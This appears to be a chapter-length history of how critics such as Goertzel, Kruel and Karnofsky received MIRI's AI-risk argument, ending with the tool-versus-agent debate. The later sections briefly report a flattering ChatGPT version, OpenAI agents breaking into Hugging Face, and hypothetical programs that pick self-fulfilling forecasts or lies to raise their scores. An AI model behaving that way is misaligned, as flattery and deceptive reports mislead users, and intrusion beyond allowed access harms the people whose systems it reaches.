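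Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley avoid the problem by leaving the far future out. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they say that the longtermist argument proves too much, because it would justify ruinous sacrifices by people alive now, and no democratic government could act on it. They rely on the cost-benefit tests that American agencies already use, and count only the lives of present Americans. They think that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI, costing less than $400 billion, could cut the risk of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that is

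0.001 × 330,000,000 = 330,000 lives in expectation

at about $1.2 million each, when American agencies will pay around $10 million. They add that a government following this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

The arithmetic is sound, but it requires a risk large enough for the package to cut by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. They take their probabilities largely from Ord. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, or roughly 0.13% a decade, so the package would have to remove three quarters of that risk. It is more likely to achieve the cut for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which the superforecasters put at 9% by 2100, or about 1.2% a decade. The package would then have to remove only about a twelfth of the risk, which is at least conceivable. If such a disaster killed only a tenth of Americans,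 though, the package would save 33,000 lives at about $12 million each, slightly more than the agencies will pay.

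## Why the manner of the writing put readers off

Many readers judged the argument before weighing any of its claims. They met it in long blog posts and mailing-list messages by people they had never heard of, and they decided whether to read on partly by the tone. This helps explain why so few outsiders examined the claims in the 2000s, though it has no bearing on whether the claims are true.

### Informal, long and full of jargon

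In 2007 a reader called gaverick, who already knew Yudkowsky's work well, asked Shulman for something rigorous. According to the exchange as blakestacey copied it, gaverick had read the chapter on AI and global risk, some of the institute's essays and some posts to SL4. gaverick wrote that forwarding these texts to other people did no good because "their informality fails to impress". Yudkowsky had written the chapter for an academic press, so it was about as formal as any of his work.

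Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, had similar complaints. In a 2012 LessWrong exchange, *Academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, he said Yudkowsky's papers read like long blog posts and cited very little. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* cites nothing, though philosophers had discussed its subject for centuries. He also said readers of the Hanson debate found five ways to interpret every other paragraph and no references to check.

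The vocabulary was a problem even for people who wanted to engage and were used to abstract argument. Yudkowsky once asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of a list of statements he denied. The first item combined the orthogonality thesis with "compact" goals, "consequentialist means-end reasoning" and the falsehood of "moral internalism". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too "jargony" to know whether he agreed, and assumed that it all meant roughly the same thing. But the claims differ. Someone could reject moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it, and still expect engineers to have little trouble building a kind AI.

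The length of the writing also put readers off. LessWrong regulars often told newcomers to read all of the Sequences before arguing. One commenter complained in 2010 that the regulars often considered anyone who still disagreed afterwards too stupid to understand. Another replied that intelligent disagreement was usually well received. Most of the site's users had not done all of this reading themselves. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, about 23% of respondents said they had read almost all of the Sequences, and 8% said they had never looked at them.

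The habit lasted. After Yudkowsky debated the scientist Stephen Wolfram, a listener complained in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* that Wolfram had not "done the reading". *The low Information Density of Eliezer Yudkowsky & LessWrong*, a later post, called the writing needlessly wordy and cited Yudkowsky's ten-minute TED talk as proof that he could be brief when required to be. One reader found that ten new LessWrong posts averaged about 2,600 words, compared with about 2,900 for ten popular links on Hacker News, a technology forum. A typical LessWrong post may therefore be no longer than other writing online, though the count took him only five minutes and did not cover the Sequences.

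### Claims about the author and his circle

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) quotes a remark by Yudkowsky and points out that people could easily take it as a claim that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. Yudkowsky said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognizing "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one appeared, and Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could do it.

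The remark more or less follows from the institute's beliefs. If AI is the greatest danger to humanity and only a handful of people are working on it, each of them is unusually important. But a listener who doubted those premises heard only a claim about how important these people were.

Yudkowsky's claims about his own character were harder to excuse. In January 2002, Goertzel remarked on SL4 that everyone's motives are partly selfish, including Yudkowsky's. "Sorry, not mine", Yudkowsky answered, and he challenged Goertzel to name one thing he had done in the past year from a non-altruistic motive. He said he had spent a couple of years clearing out major emotions such as ego gratification. Goertzel replied that the simple traps are the hardest to avoid. Five years later, a critic copied the exchange into the comments on *The Superlative Summary*. The movement's most patient defender in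 that thread, who signed as "Utilitarian", did not try to justify Yudkowsky's remarks. The defender wrote that extreme ability, altruism and freedom from bias don't reliably go together, and that Yudkowsky's claim to have all three was among his most suspect.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky wrote that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to think they were more rational than other people, and that he had seen no good evidence that they were. Supporters had referred him to the Sequences, most of which he had read and enjoyed, but he said that a series of sensible essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play. He would have been more impressed by a successful business, a major prize or a clear innovation.

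Karnofsky also thought the belief was bad for the institute's work. People who assume that outsiders reject their arguments because outsiders reason badly have little reason to improve the arguments. A LessWrong thread about Goertzel's essay *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* contains a small example. One participant compared a critic to a detective who picks a man at random from the phone book and reports that he has no alibi. The comparison was a fair way to explain a mistake about evidence, but the participant also told the critic that "in LW terms, you are failing basic reasoning", which treated the community as the judge of whether the critic could reason.

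### Credentials and publications

Yudkowsky has no university degree, and the institute could not make up for this with senior staff. Muehlhauser said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had gone from intern to executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute. When a reader asked whether this would look bad, he was not very worried, though he granted that the speed of his rise was awkward.

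Well-known supporters did not help much either. Karnofsky thought that claims this important should have won stronger endorsements if the institute had argued them well. People had mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil to him, but he could find no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. From their talks, he gathered that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and that Kurzweil expected safety to come from openness and strong institutions.

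Some of the harshest comments on the Singularity Institute's lack of publications came from LessWrong users. In the comments on *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, from early 2012, one user recalled the institute saying it had enough material for 30 or 40 papers on decision theory, yet as far as this user could see, nobody there had published anything in any science. A commenter who had been to graduate school in physics wrote that immodesty is a well-known sign of a crank, and that Stephen Hawking did not call it Hawking radiation. Another brought up Greg Egan, a science-fiction novelist who had co-written a physics paper with the mathematician John Baez. Baez called Egan incredibly smart. Egan's case suggests that academics will accept a talented outsider who does work they can check.

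### "Robot Cult"

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, objected to nearly everything about the movement. In October 2007, in the discussion under *The Superlative Summary*, he called Yudkowsky the would-be high priest of a would-be "Robot Cult". Carrico liked Bostrom and took his arguments seriously, but thought Bostrom gave the others a respectability they had not earned and would damage his own reputation by doing so.

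Another critic in the thread traced the movement's ideas to Ayn Rand and science fiction, and quoted a novel about machine minds that cannot hold contradictory beliefs. He also recalled a 2004 message on SL4 in which a member reproached himself for having almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to code an AI. The critic said nobody on the list seemed to find this odd. "Utilitarian" agreed that the chance of an amateur building a dangerous AI over the holidays was close to zero.

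"Utilitarian" accepted that the movement resembled religion in some ways but said that environmentalism and socialism did too, so critics still had to examine the substance. The critic answered that nobody inside the movement could do that impartially because it was a cult, which he defined as a group whose leader nobody may challenge. "Utilitarian" listed nine prominent figures, from Kurzweil to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and pointed out that they criticized one another's ideas. This is a good answer to the definition, but it could not satisfy someone who had already decided that insiders were unable to judge.

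Three years later, LessWrong users tried to settle the matter with published checklists for identifying cults. One found that the movement fitted none of seven lists. A second went through two of the lists point by point and concluded that LessWrong was probably a cult on both. A third used the same two, counted two to four matches out of six on one and two to six on the other, and concluded that it probably wasn't. The third user also offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's pay turned out to be far above that of researchers at similar non-profits. Someone looked up the tax filing and found that he was paid $88,610 in 2008, a comfortable but not extravagant salary in a town where the median income was about $69,000.

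### How an advocate might do harm

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* went beyond complaints about tone and argued that Yudkowsky had made human extinction more likely. Its author, a graduate student in pure mathematics, also wrote *Other Existential Risks*.

The post compares the way people store opinions to LessWrong's voting system, in which readers push a comment's score up or down. When a speaker says something unbelievable, listeners mark down the speaker and whatever else the speaker stands for, whether or not the speaker is right. The effect is stronger if the claim sounds like a bid for status, because people are quick to suspect anyone who wants more than they deserve. It then spreads to people who never heard the speaker, who avoid the subject for fear of being associated with it.

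Most of the author's fellow students who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and the author believed that hearing of him had made them less inclined to think about existential risk. The author concluded from this that donations to the institute probably did harm, and advised donors to withhold money until the institute made its staff more careful about what they said.

Shulman thought the institute had done some damage of this kind but had been a positive influence overall. Checking this would have required knowing how many readers the writing won over, how many it put off, and how much help each group could have given. Suppose 1,000 people read an essay and 10 of them become active supporters. Another 300 dislike it, and the chance that each of them will ever help falls from 2% to 1%. That is an expected loss of three supporters, so the essay still gains seven overall. But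 if the 300 are AI researchers, and one researcher helps as much as ten ordinary supporters, the loss is equivalent to 30 supporters and the essay does more harm than good. Nobody had figures for any of this, so although the mechanism is plausible, the conclusion about donations was a guess.

The author understood Vassar to think that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be of any use, but allowed that this might be a misunderstanding and invited Vassar to clarify. If Vassar did hold this view, it was harmful, because it meant dismissing any expert who judges strangers by how they talk.

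In February 2014, the author added a note to this post and to *Other Existential Risks*. The note says that the criticism did not apply to MIRI as it was by then, that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the post's concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong contributor called Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko harshly and banned discussion of the idea. Roko left the site. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the monster that kills anyone who looks at it. The ban brought the idea far more readers than the post alone would have.

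A newcomer commenting on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* a few weeks later called the affair an extreme public-relations disaster and was surprised that hardly anyone on LessWrong had noticed. The newcomer thought an outsider who knew nothing else about the site could only conclude that it was some kind of cult. The site had also lost one of the few people who could write for outsiders. A long-standing reader had seriously considered that Yudkowsky might have gone mad. Others found the affair confusing and ignored it. One persistent critic of the institute later said he had voiced no criticism before the affair.

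The basilisk was still damaging LessWrong's reputation in 2014, when the online magazine Slate introduced it to a general audience as "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time." Many people first heard of LessWrong through that article. The episode isn't evidence about superintelligence, but it gave anyone who suspected LessWrong was a cult a short, memorable story to tell.

### In defence of the blogs

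Some of the length had a purpose. Most people dismiss talk of superintelligence by reflex because it sounds absurd, and one LessWrong user described helping them get past that reflex as part of the site's mission. This takes preparation, which may be why Yudkowsky wrote so much about evidence and self-deception before asking readers to accept his conclusions about AI. Another user thought AI was a bad teaching example and wrote that it would be better to practise on claims that sound absurd but have plenty of data behind them.

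Readers of *The low Information Density of Eliezer Yudkowsky & LessWrong* gave other reasons. Short statements are easy to misread, so repeating a point with different examples narrows down what it can mean. Yudkowsky was also trying to create a community, and he had to distinguish it from sceptics, libertarians, science-fiction fans and others who might have mistaken it for their own. One reader thought the imagery had worked well at the time on a certain kind of young person, but it no longer worked on him.

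The blogs also reached people who would never have read a journal, including many of the institute's visiting fellows. Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, reached still more people. One fan said it had helped in every conversation about existential risk with people of the same age. Others replied that this worked only on people who had already read the story, whereas a published paper impresses even those who haven't. Years later, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage told Yudkowsky that he read far more of his papers than his blog posts. Yudkowsky answered that papers took too much time, and guessed that he would affect the world more by producing a hundred times as much of the writing Brundage liked less.

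He was sometimes more modest than his reputation suggested. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, quotes him telling readers of the quantum mechanics essays to compare them with a textbook and to ask a physicist they trusted whether he had got anything wrong. *Don’t Revere The Bearer Of Good Info*, a LessWrong post, warned readers against hero-worship. It described an experiment in which people rated quiz questioners above the people answering, even though they knew the roles had been assigned at random. A blogger has the same advantage as the questioner, because he chooses the subjects.

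Mockery can't show that an argument is wrong. Carrico's thread contains plenty of it, including long passages from a website about narcissism, and very little about what a superintelligence would do. The defenders were right to ask for more than mockery. But nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. Famous physicists, for example, receive several theories of everything a month. It is reasonable for readers to use tone and credentials to guess what is worth reading.

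### The dispute over academic papers

By 2012 much of this criticism was coming from the institute's supporters. Commenters on *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* were responding to Muehlhauser, who had listed *Creating Friendly AI*, the Sequences and the Harry Potter story among Yudkowsky's achievements. One reader told him how outsiders would hear that list: a document from 11 years ago that its author now considers obsolete, some blog posts that some people like, and a new version of Harry Potter. Several people advised the institute to publish. Others suggested that it prove its ability by solving a hard problem in mathematics or programming. One proposed that Muehlhauser stay humble and leave the arrogant statements to Yudkowsky, since everyone already expected them from him, and that others ghost-write more of them if necessary. Someone objected that Scientology would do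 it this way.

That year Muehlhauser also read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism. He replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted the reply strongly in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser's remedy included more academic papers, but Alyssa Vance argued against them in June 2012 in *Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum*. She wrote that papers take months or years to appear, hardly anyone reads them, most people outside universities can't access them, and academia rewards conformity. The community's ideas had come from conversations and mailing lists, and she could not remember a paper ever convincing her of an informal philosophical argument.

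Muehlhauser accepted much of this in *Academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*. He had just spent three hours talking about Friendly AI with Yudkowsky and two others, and thought they had covered more than a 20-page paper could. He thought the purpose of papers was to reach people whom nothing else would reach. Busy scientists use peer review to decide what to read, and writing a paper forces the writer to be clear and to connect the idea with earlier work. Publishing papers also proves that an organization can do research, which is hard to prove by saying that "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about".

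Vance doubted that peer review was the real obstacle. She thought academics who gave it as their reason for ignoring the institute would probably find another, because most of its staff had no connection with a leading university. She also knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one paper published. Muehlhauser answered that the careers of the institute's researchers did not depend on any particular journal, so they could submit elsewhere if an editor demanded pointless revisions.

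When Vance asked who had come to the subject through papers, Muehlhauser said that he was still collecting the evidence and didn't have permission to share most of it. He named two people, Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny, who had both come through *Astronomical Waste*. Matheny may be the gaverick of 2007, though the shared name doesn't prove it. Another reader said that Bostrom's papers had increased his interest in the field, partly because they had passed peer review but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

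Muehlhauser had the better argument about outsiders. Vance showed that papers were a poor place to develop ideas, but Muehlhauser had never denied this. When Muehlhauser listed his reasons for publishing, he did not think to include original research.

### What the complaints can prove

Almost everyone quoted here wrote about the subject on a blog or forum, so they had read long enough to care about it. People who closed the page after one paragraph left no comment. Some of the most important testimony is second-hand, including the reactions of the mathematics students and the people gaverick forwarded the essays to.

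People are also unreliable about their own reasons, and may blame the style when they find the conclusion incredible or forgive it when they like the conclusion. The newcomer who called the basilisk affair a disaster had been convinced by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson that technological risks deserved much more attention, so the warning signs had not kept that reader from being persuaded. The best test would be to give the same argument in two styles to similar groups of readers, but none of the people in these disputes tried it.

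### The 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which avoids several problems of the earlier writing. It is a single volume of fewer than 300 pages from a major publisher, with longer answers to objections on a website. It also had the kind of endorsements that Karnofsky had found lacking, including one from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. It became a New York Times bestseller.

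Critics still made some of the old complaints. They pointed out that the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink, but almost no research on real systems. The science writer Adam Becker wrote in the Atlantic that the book lacked an evidence-based scientific case. Yudkowsky had been teaching through parables since the Sequences, and readers still disagreed about whether the parables explained an argument or substituted for one.

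The book's success is weak evidence that better presentation would have worked in 2007, because by 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots and the heads of leading AI companies had publicly warned of human extinction. One reader of *The low Information Density of Eliezer Yudkowsky & LessWrong* doubted that anyone still needed to rewrite the old essays, because people were already asking what jobs they would have and what their children should learn.

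## Critics ask for the argument in explicit steps

Between 2010 and 2012, three critics who knew the Singularity Institute's writing well complained that nobody there had set out the argument as premises leading to a conclusion. They were Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research; Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong reader XiXiDu, who had asked for formulas; and Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities at GiveWell. Goertzel and Karnofsky each wrote out the argument themselves to have something definite to disagree with.

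### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel described his own AI project on his blog, and readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped it would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the institute's claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but said that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

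Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had found no clear logical argument for the claim. He promised to revise his post if anyone sent him one. Meanwhile he put together four premises from things he had often heard people around the institute say:

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though he had doubts |
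| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them | Doubtful, because human values keep changing and seem fairly robust |
| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could do little to stop it | Possible, but he could not estimate the odds, and very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human |
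| A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably Friendly design would very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist | No strong opinion, because the answer probably depends on the design |

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed for anyone who accepted all four premises. In the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one reader replied that he had misdescribed the premise about values. The worry was mainly that programmers would fail to give an AGI roughly human values in the first place, because they underestimate how complex those values are, and less that the AGI would drift away from them later. This was a good correction, because Goertzel's evidence was that values survive change among humans, who already have them, and that shows little about how hard it is to put them into a machine.

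He also doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible, because any proof would rely on current physics, which scientists may revise, and because nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. The one design he thought might allow a proof, his own GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to build. Yudkowsky later replied to this kind of criticism that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. A proof that the AI's goals would stay stable while it rewrote itself would only give the project a chance, and most of the work lay in choosing the right goals.

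Goertzel wanted to learn from experiments instead. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot servants, study their ethics and intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. This plan is reckless if early systems are capable of a hard takeoff and ordinary science otherwise, so the disagreement about method was largely about takeoff.

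The two sides continued their discussion in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which began with a list of points they agreed on, including that humanity is on a risky course. One reader was puzzled that Goertzel seemed to find it "almost obvious" that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, yet was going ahead with his own AGI. His belief and his work are compatible if he expected plenty of warning before any explosion.

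### Multiplying the premises

Kruel kept asking what evidence supported the institute, and he argued that its case needed many premises to hold at once. Suppose the premises are that superhuman AI arrives within decades, that it improves itself very quickly, that its goals are dangerous by default, that people fail to stop it, and that safety research done now could have changed the outcome. If someone gives each of them an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is

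0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

A person can find every step likely and still have reason to think the whole case is probably wrong. This is useful to keep in mind when judging a long argument, because readers who agree with five steps in a row tend to feel they have agreed with the conclusion.

The calculation misleads when the premises depend on one another. Each probability after the first should be conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, an AI that improves itself very quickly would also be harder to stop, so someone who expects rapid self-improvement should raise their estimate that the AI will be hard to stop. If the first premise has an 80% chance and each of the other four has a 95% chance given those before it, the result is 0.8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 65%. Dependence can also lower the total. If five premises each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them are true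 can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related.

The number of steps also affects the result. A critic who splits each premise in two and gives all ten parts 80% gets 11%, although nothing about AI has changed. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but once a candidate has cleared three hurdles, the forecaster has probably underestimated his chances at the other three.

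Several routes may also lead to the same disaster. If a fast takeoff has a 33% chance of causing it and some slower, independent process has a 20% chance, the chance of disaster is 1 − (0.67 × 0.8) ≈ 46%.

Muehlhauser made this kind of reply in 2012. Many people thought the institute's work mattered only if there was a hard takeoff, so he gave a shorter argument that didn't assume one. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, because they are easy to copy and modify, and that they will not necessarily do what people want. Research can improve the odds, he said, but it may take so long that it should begin now. He also returned to the institute's earlier point about surplus hardware, arguing that billions of copies of an AI could shift power to machines quickly even if none of them improved itself.

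The shorter argument is easier to accept because it claims less. "Machines will not necessarily do what people want" is a much weaker claim than "anyone who succeeds will probably kill everyone", and anyone defending the stronger claim still needs the extra premises. Multiplying the probabilities of those premises is a fair test as long as each estimate assumes the earlier premises are true. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to do this about a decade later.

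### Karnofsky's review

GiveWell's readers had been asking about the institute for some time. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that he knew the subject only from the two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He then read much more, including the Hanson debate, and argued with supporters, including the donor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn hoped the institute would develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AGI down if it misbehaves. GiveWell (2011) published their exchange, in which Karnofsky objected that some of this work was like designing Facebook before the Internet existed.

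Karnofsky published his full review on LessWrong in 2012. He thanked Kruel for comments on a draft, along with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He thought the institute's arguments were too vague for anyone to refute, so he did not claim to have refuted them.

Karnofsky first asked readers to imagine that the institute had succeeded in producing a formal argument that its AGI would be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a disastrous result above 90%. The argument might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AGI might have a flawed picture of the world that nobody notices until the AGI has already changed a great deal. Cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when people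 cannot test and correct them along the way.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know this in advance. Human values are complicated, but their complexity is finite, and Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong. That reply concedes a lot to Karnofsky, who had complained that the institute planned to switch on an all-powerful machine without any chance to guess wrong first.

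Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked. Specialized programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or safety might come with ability, since programmers could judge the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri only by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. One reader added that if AGI takes thousands of people to build, a small non-profit can't afford it, and if one person can build it, that person probably won't work for the institute.

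Karnofsky's record is mixed here. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), its advisers thought the institute's research was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and deep learning has dominated the field since. But the distinction between a capable system and a well-behaved one still matters. In 2025, ChatGPT's developer had to withdraw a highly capable version because it flattered users.

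### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's best-known objection began with Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road. He called such a program a tool, and contrasted it with an agent that carries out its own plans:

tool: calculate which action would score highest, then show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives

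agent: calculate which action would score highest, then do it

If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought an AGI built this way would be extremely useful and much safer. It could also help people design a safe agent later and test the design first. He argued that nearly all existing software worked this way, so this should be the default picture of AGI. Yet the institute seemed to assume that an AGI would be an agent, and Omohundro's paper on AI drives defined an AI as a system that acts in the world to achieve its goals.

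Some supporters had already told Karnofsky in conversation that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He replied that it could stop after a fixed number of improvements and leave a better tool. Others feared that a tool would do something dangerous to collect data, but he thought it could work with the data it had and tell the user what other data would help. He gave more weight to the prospect that someone would build an agent to get ahead of rivals. But he argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the world would need security measures against such people rather than more theory.

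In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky accepted that tools might be somewhat safer but denied that calling a program a tool made its mathematics any easier to get right. He argued in a longer reply that "Show the user the best plan" is harder to carry out than it sounds. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict what each plan would do, search among far more plans than it can ever check, and explain the result, and it can go wrong at any of these steps.

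If programmers score a program by the accuracy of its forecasts, it can do well by choosing forecasts that make themselves true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank. If they score it by how well things turn out afterwards, the highest-scoring report may be a lie that leads to a good result. The program's plans are also hard to explain. Deep Blue's reason for a chess move was a search through a vast number of positions, and nobody can tell from reading a DNA sequence whether it will produce a protein that cures cancer. A user's approval adds little safety if they have to take the plan on trust.

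Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already handles such problems. He would not understand Google Maps by looking inside it, but he can get the information he needs from its display. Yudkowsky had pointed out that the winning entry for Netflix's prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, but Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it could see why it made its recommendations. His guess was reasonable for software that people design piece by piece, but it fits modern neural networks poorly, because nobody writes their inner workings.

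Yudkowsky also denied that most software asks for permission. A computer reallocates its memory without a user's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People keep a human in the process only when the human's advice is worth the delay. In the comments on Karnofsky's review, a system administrator described the same pattern in his own work. When one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. He found this progression from tool to agent natural, but said it had taken him many errors to learn how to do it without making a mess. Muehlhauser made a similar point about competition, arguing that even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent.

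Yudkowsky had a fair defence against the charge of neglect. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, others favoured different solutions, and none of Good, Minsky and Vinge had settled on tools. The institute could hardly have answered every proposal in advance. But Karnofsky had found a real gap, as Muehlhauser admitted.

### The complaints about the organization

Karnofsky argued separately that the Singularity Institute was the wrong group for the job even if its argument was right. He criticized its lack of endorsements, its high opinion of its own rationality, and its failure to set goals by which anyone could measure its research. Its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. A theft in 2009 equaled 22% of the institute's budget that year. He advised donors to hold back their money, perhaps in a fund for existential risk that could support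 a better organization later.

Holden Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. In the comments on Muehlhauser (2012), *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser counted 13,940 words across the three official replies. Some readers thought Muehlhauser's reply was thin, and one summed up most of its arguments as "yes we are bad but we will improve".

The institute's leaders were frank about its management problems. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization. When Muehlhauser became director and phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Several of his improvements came directly from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. One reader worried that people who had skipped the basics of management might also have skipped the basics of AI. The history counts against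 the staff's claim to be unusually rational in general, although someone who is bad at bookkeeping can still be good at mathematics.

By then three or four people were regularly checking the institute's bank accounts, and Muehlhauser was interviewing bookkeepers so that an accountant could eventually audit the books. The institute's work also changed. According to an October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, the staff were organizing research workshops, and one researcher was developing mathematics from a workshop held the previous November.

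### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016, four years after his review, Karnofsky was a leading advocate of work on AI risk. He announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the cause would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization he then led. He explained the reversal in two essays that year.

Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* shows how much Holden Karnofsky's earlier view had depended on what he thought experts believed. He had assumed that a topic this important must have experts, and that they were silent because they had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess at those counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly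 uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

The reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also surprised Karnofsky. He thought its message was close to what the institute had been saying for years, and he had expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and the criticisms he saw did not persuade him. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions and did not belong to any branch of computer science.

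This was a good reason to stop counting the experts' silence against the institute, but it was not evidence that the institute was right. Karnofsky also lowered his opinion of the tool argument partly because he never saw an AI researcher use it. That inference from silence is also weak if researchers had hardly thought about the subject.

His technical reasons for changing his mind were better. He thought reinforcement learning might produce a good agent more easily than a good tool. He had also expected programmers to be able to see how a tool reached its answers, but deep learning produced systems whose reasoning was very hard to inspect. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still did not rule out tools, and he admitted he might have been wrong to change his mind.

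### The tool objection in 2026

The first popular chatbots resembled Karnofsky's tools. They answered a question and stopped, and they could write essays and programs without any obvious goal of their own. This counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Chatbots could answer an enormous range of questions before they could reliably carry out long plans.

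Developers then turned the same kind of model into an agent by putting a fairly simple program around it. The model generates a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, but they can also easily put the instruction to act back in.

Customers have good reasons to want agents that act without approval. If a coding job takes 200 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, approval adds 100 minutes. Coding agents often ask before they run a risky command, but users can often turn the questions off, much as the system administrator did with his own programs. Large companies with their own safety teams sell agents to ordinary businesses, so the people who build agents are also some of the main users of safety research. Karnofsky had pictured the builder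 of an agent as someone greedy and shortsighted who would ignore that research.

He was also too confident that a system that only answers questions would have no reason to mislead. The flattering version of ChatGPT told people what they wanted to hear without needing any power to act. Still, withholding that power limits the damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could run commands and reach other computers. A model that could only answer questions could have told someone how to break in, but that person would still have had to decide to do it.

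## How philosophers and computer scientists restated the argument

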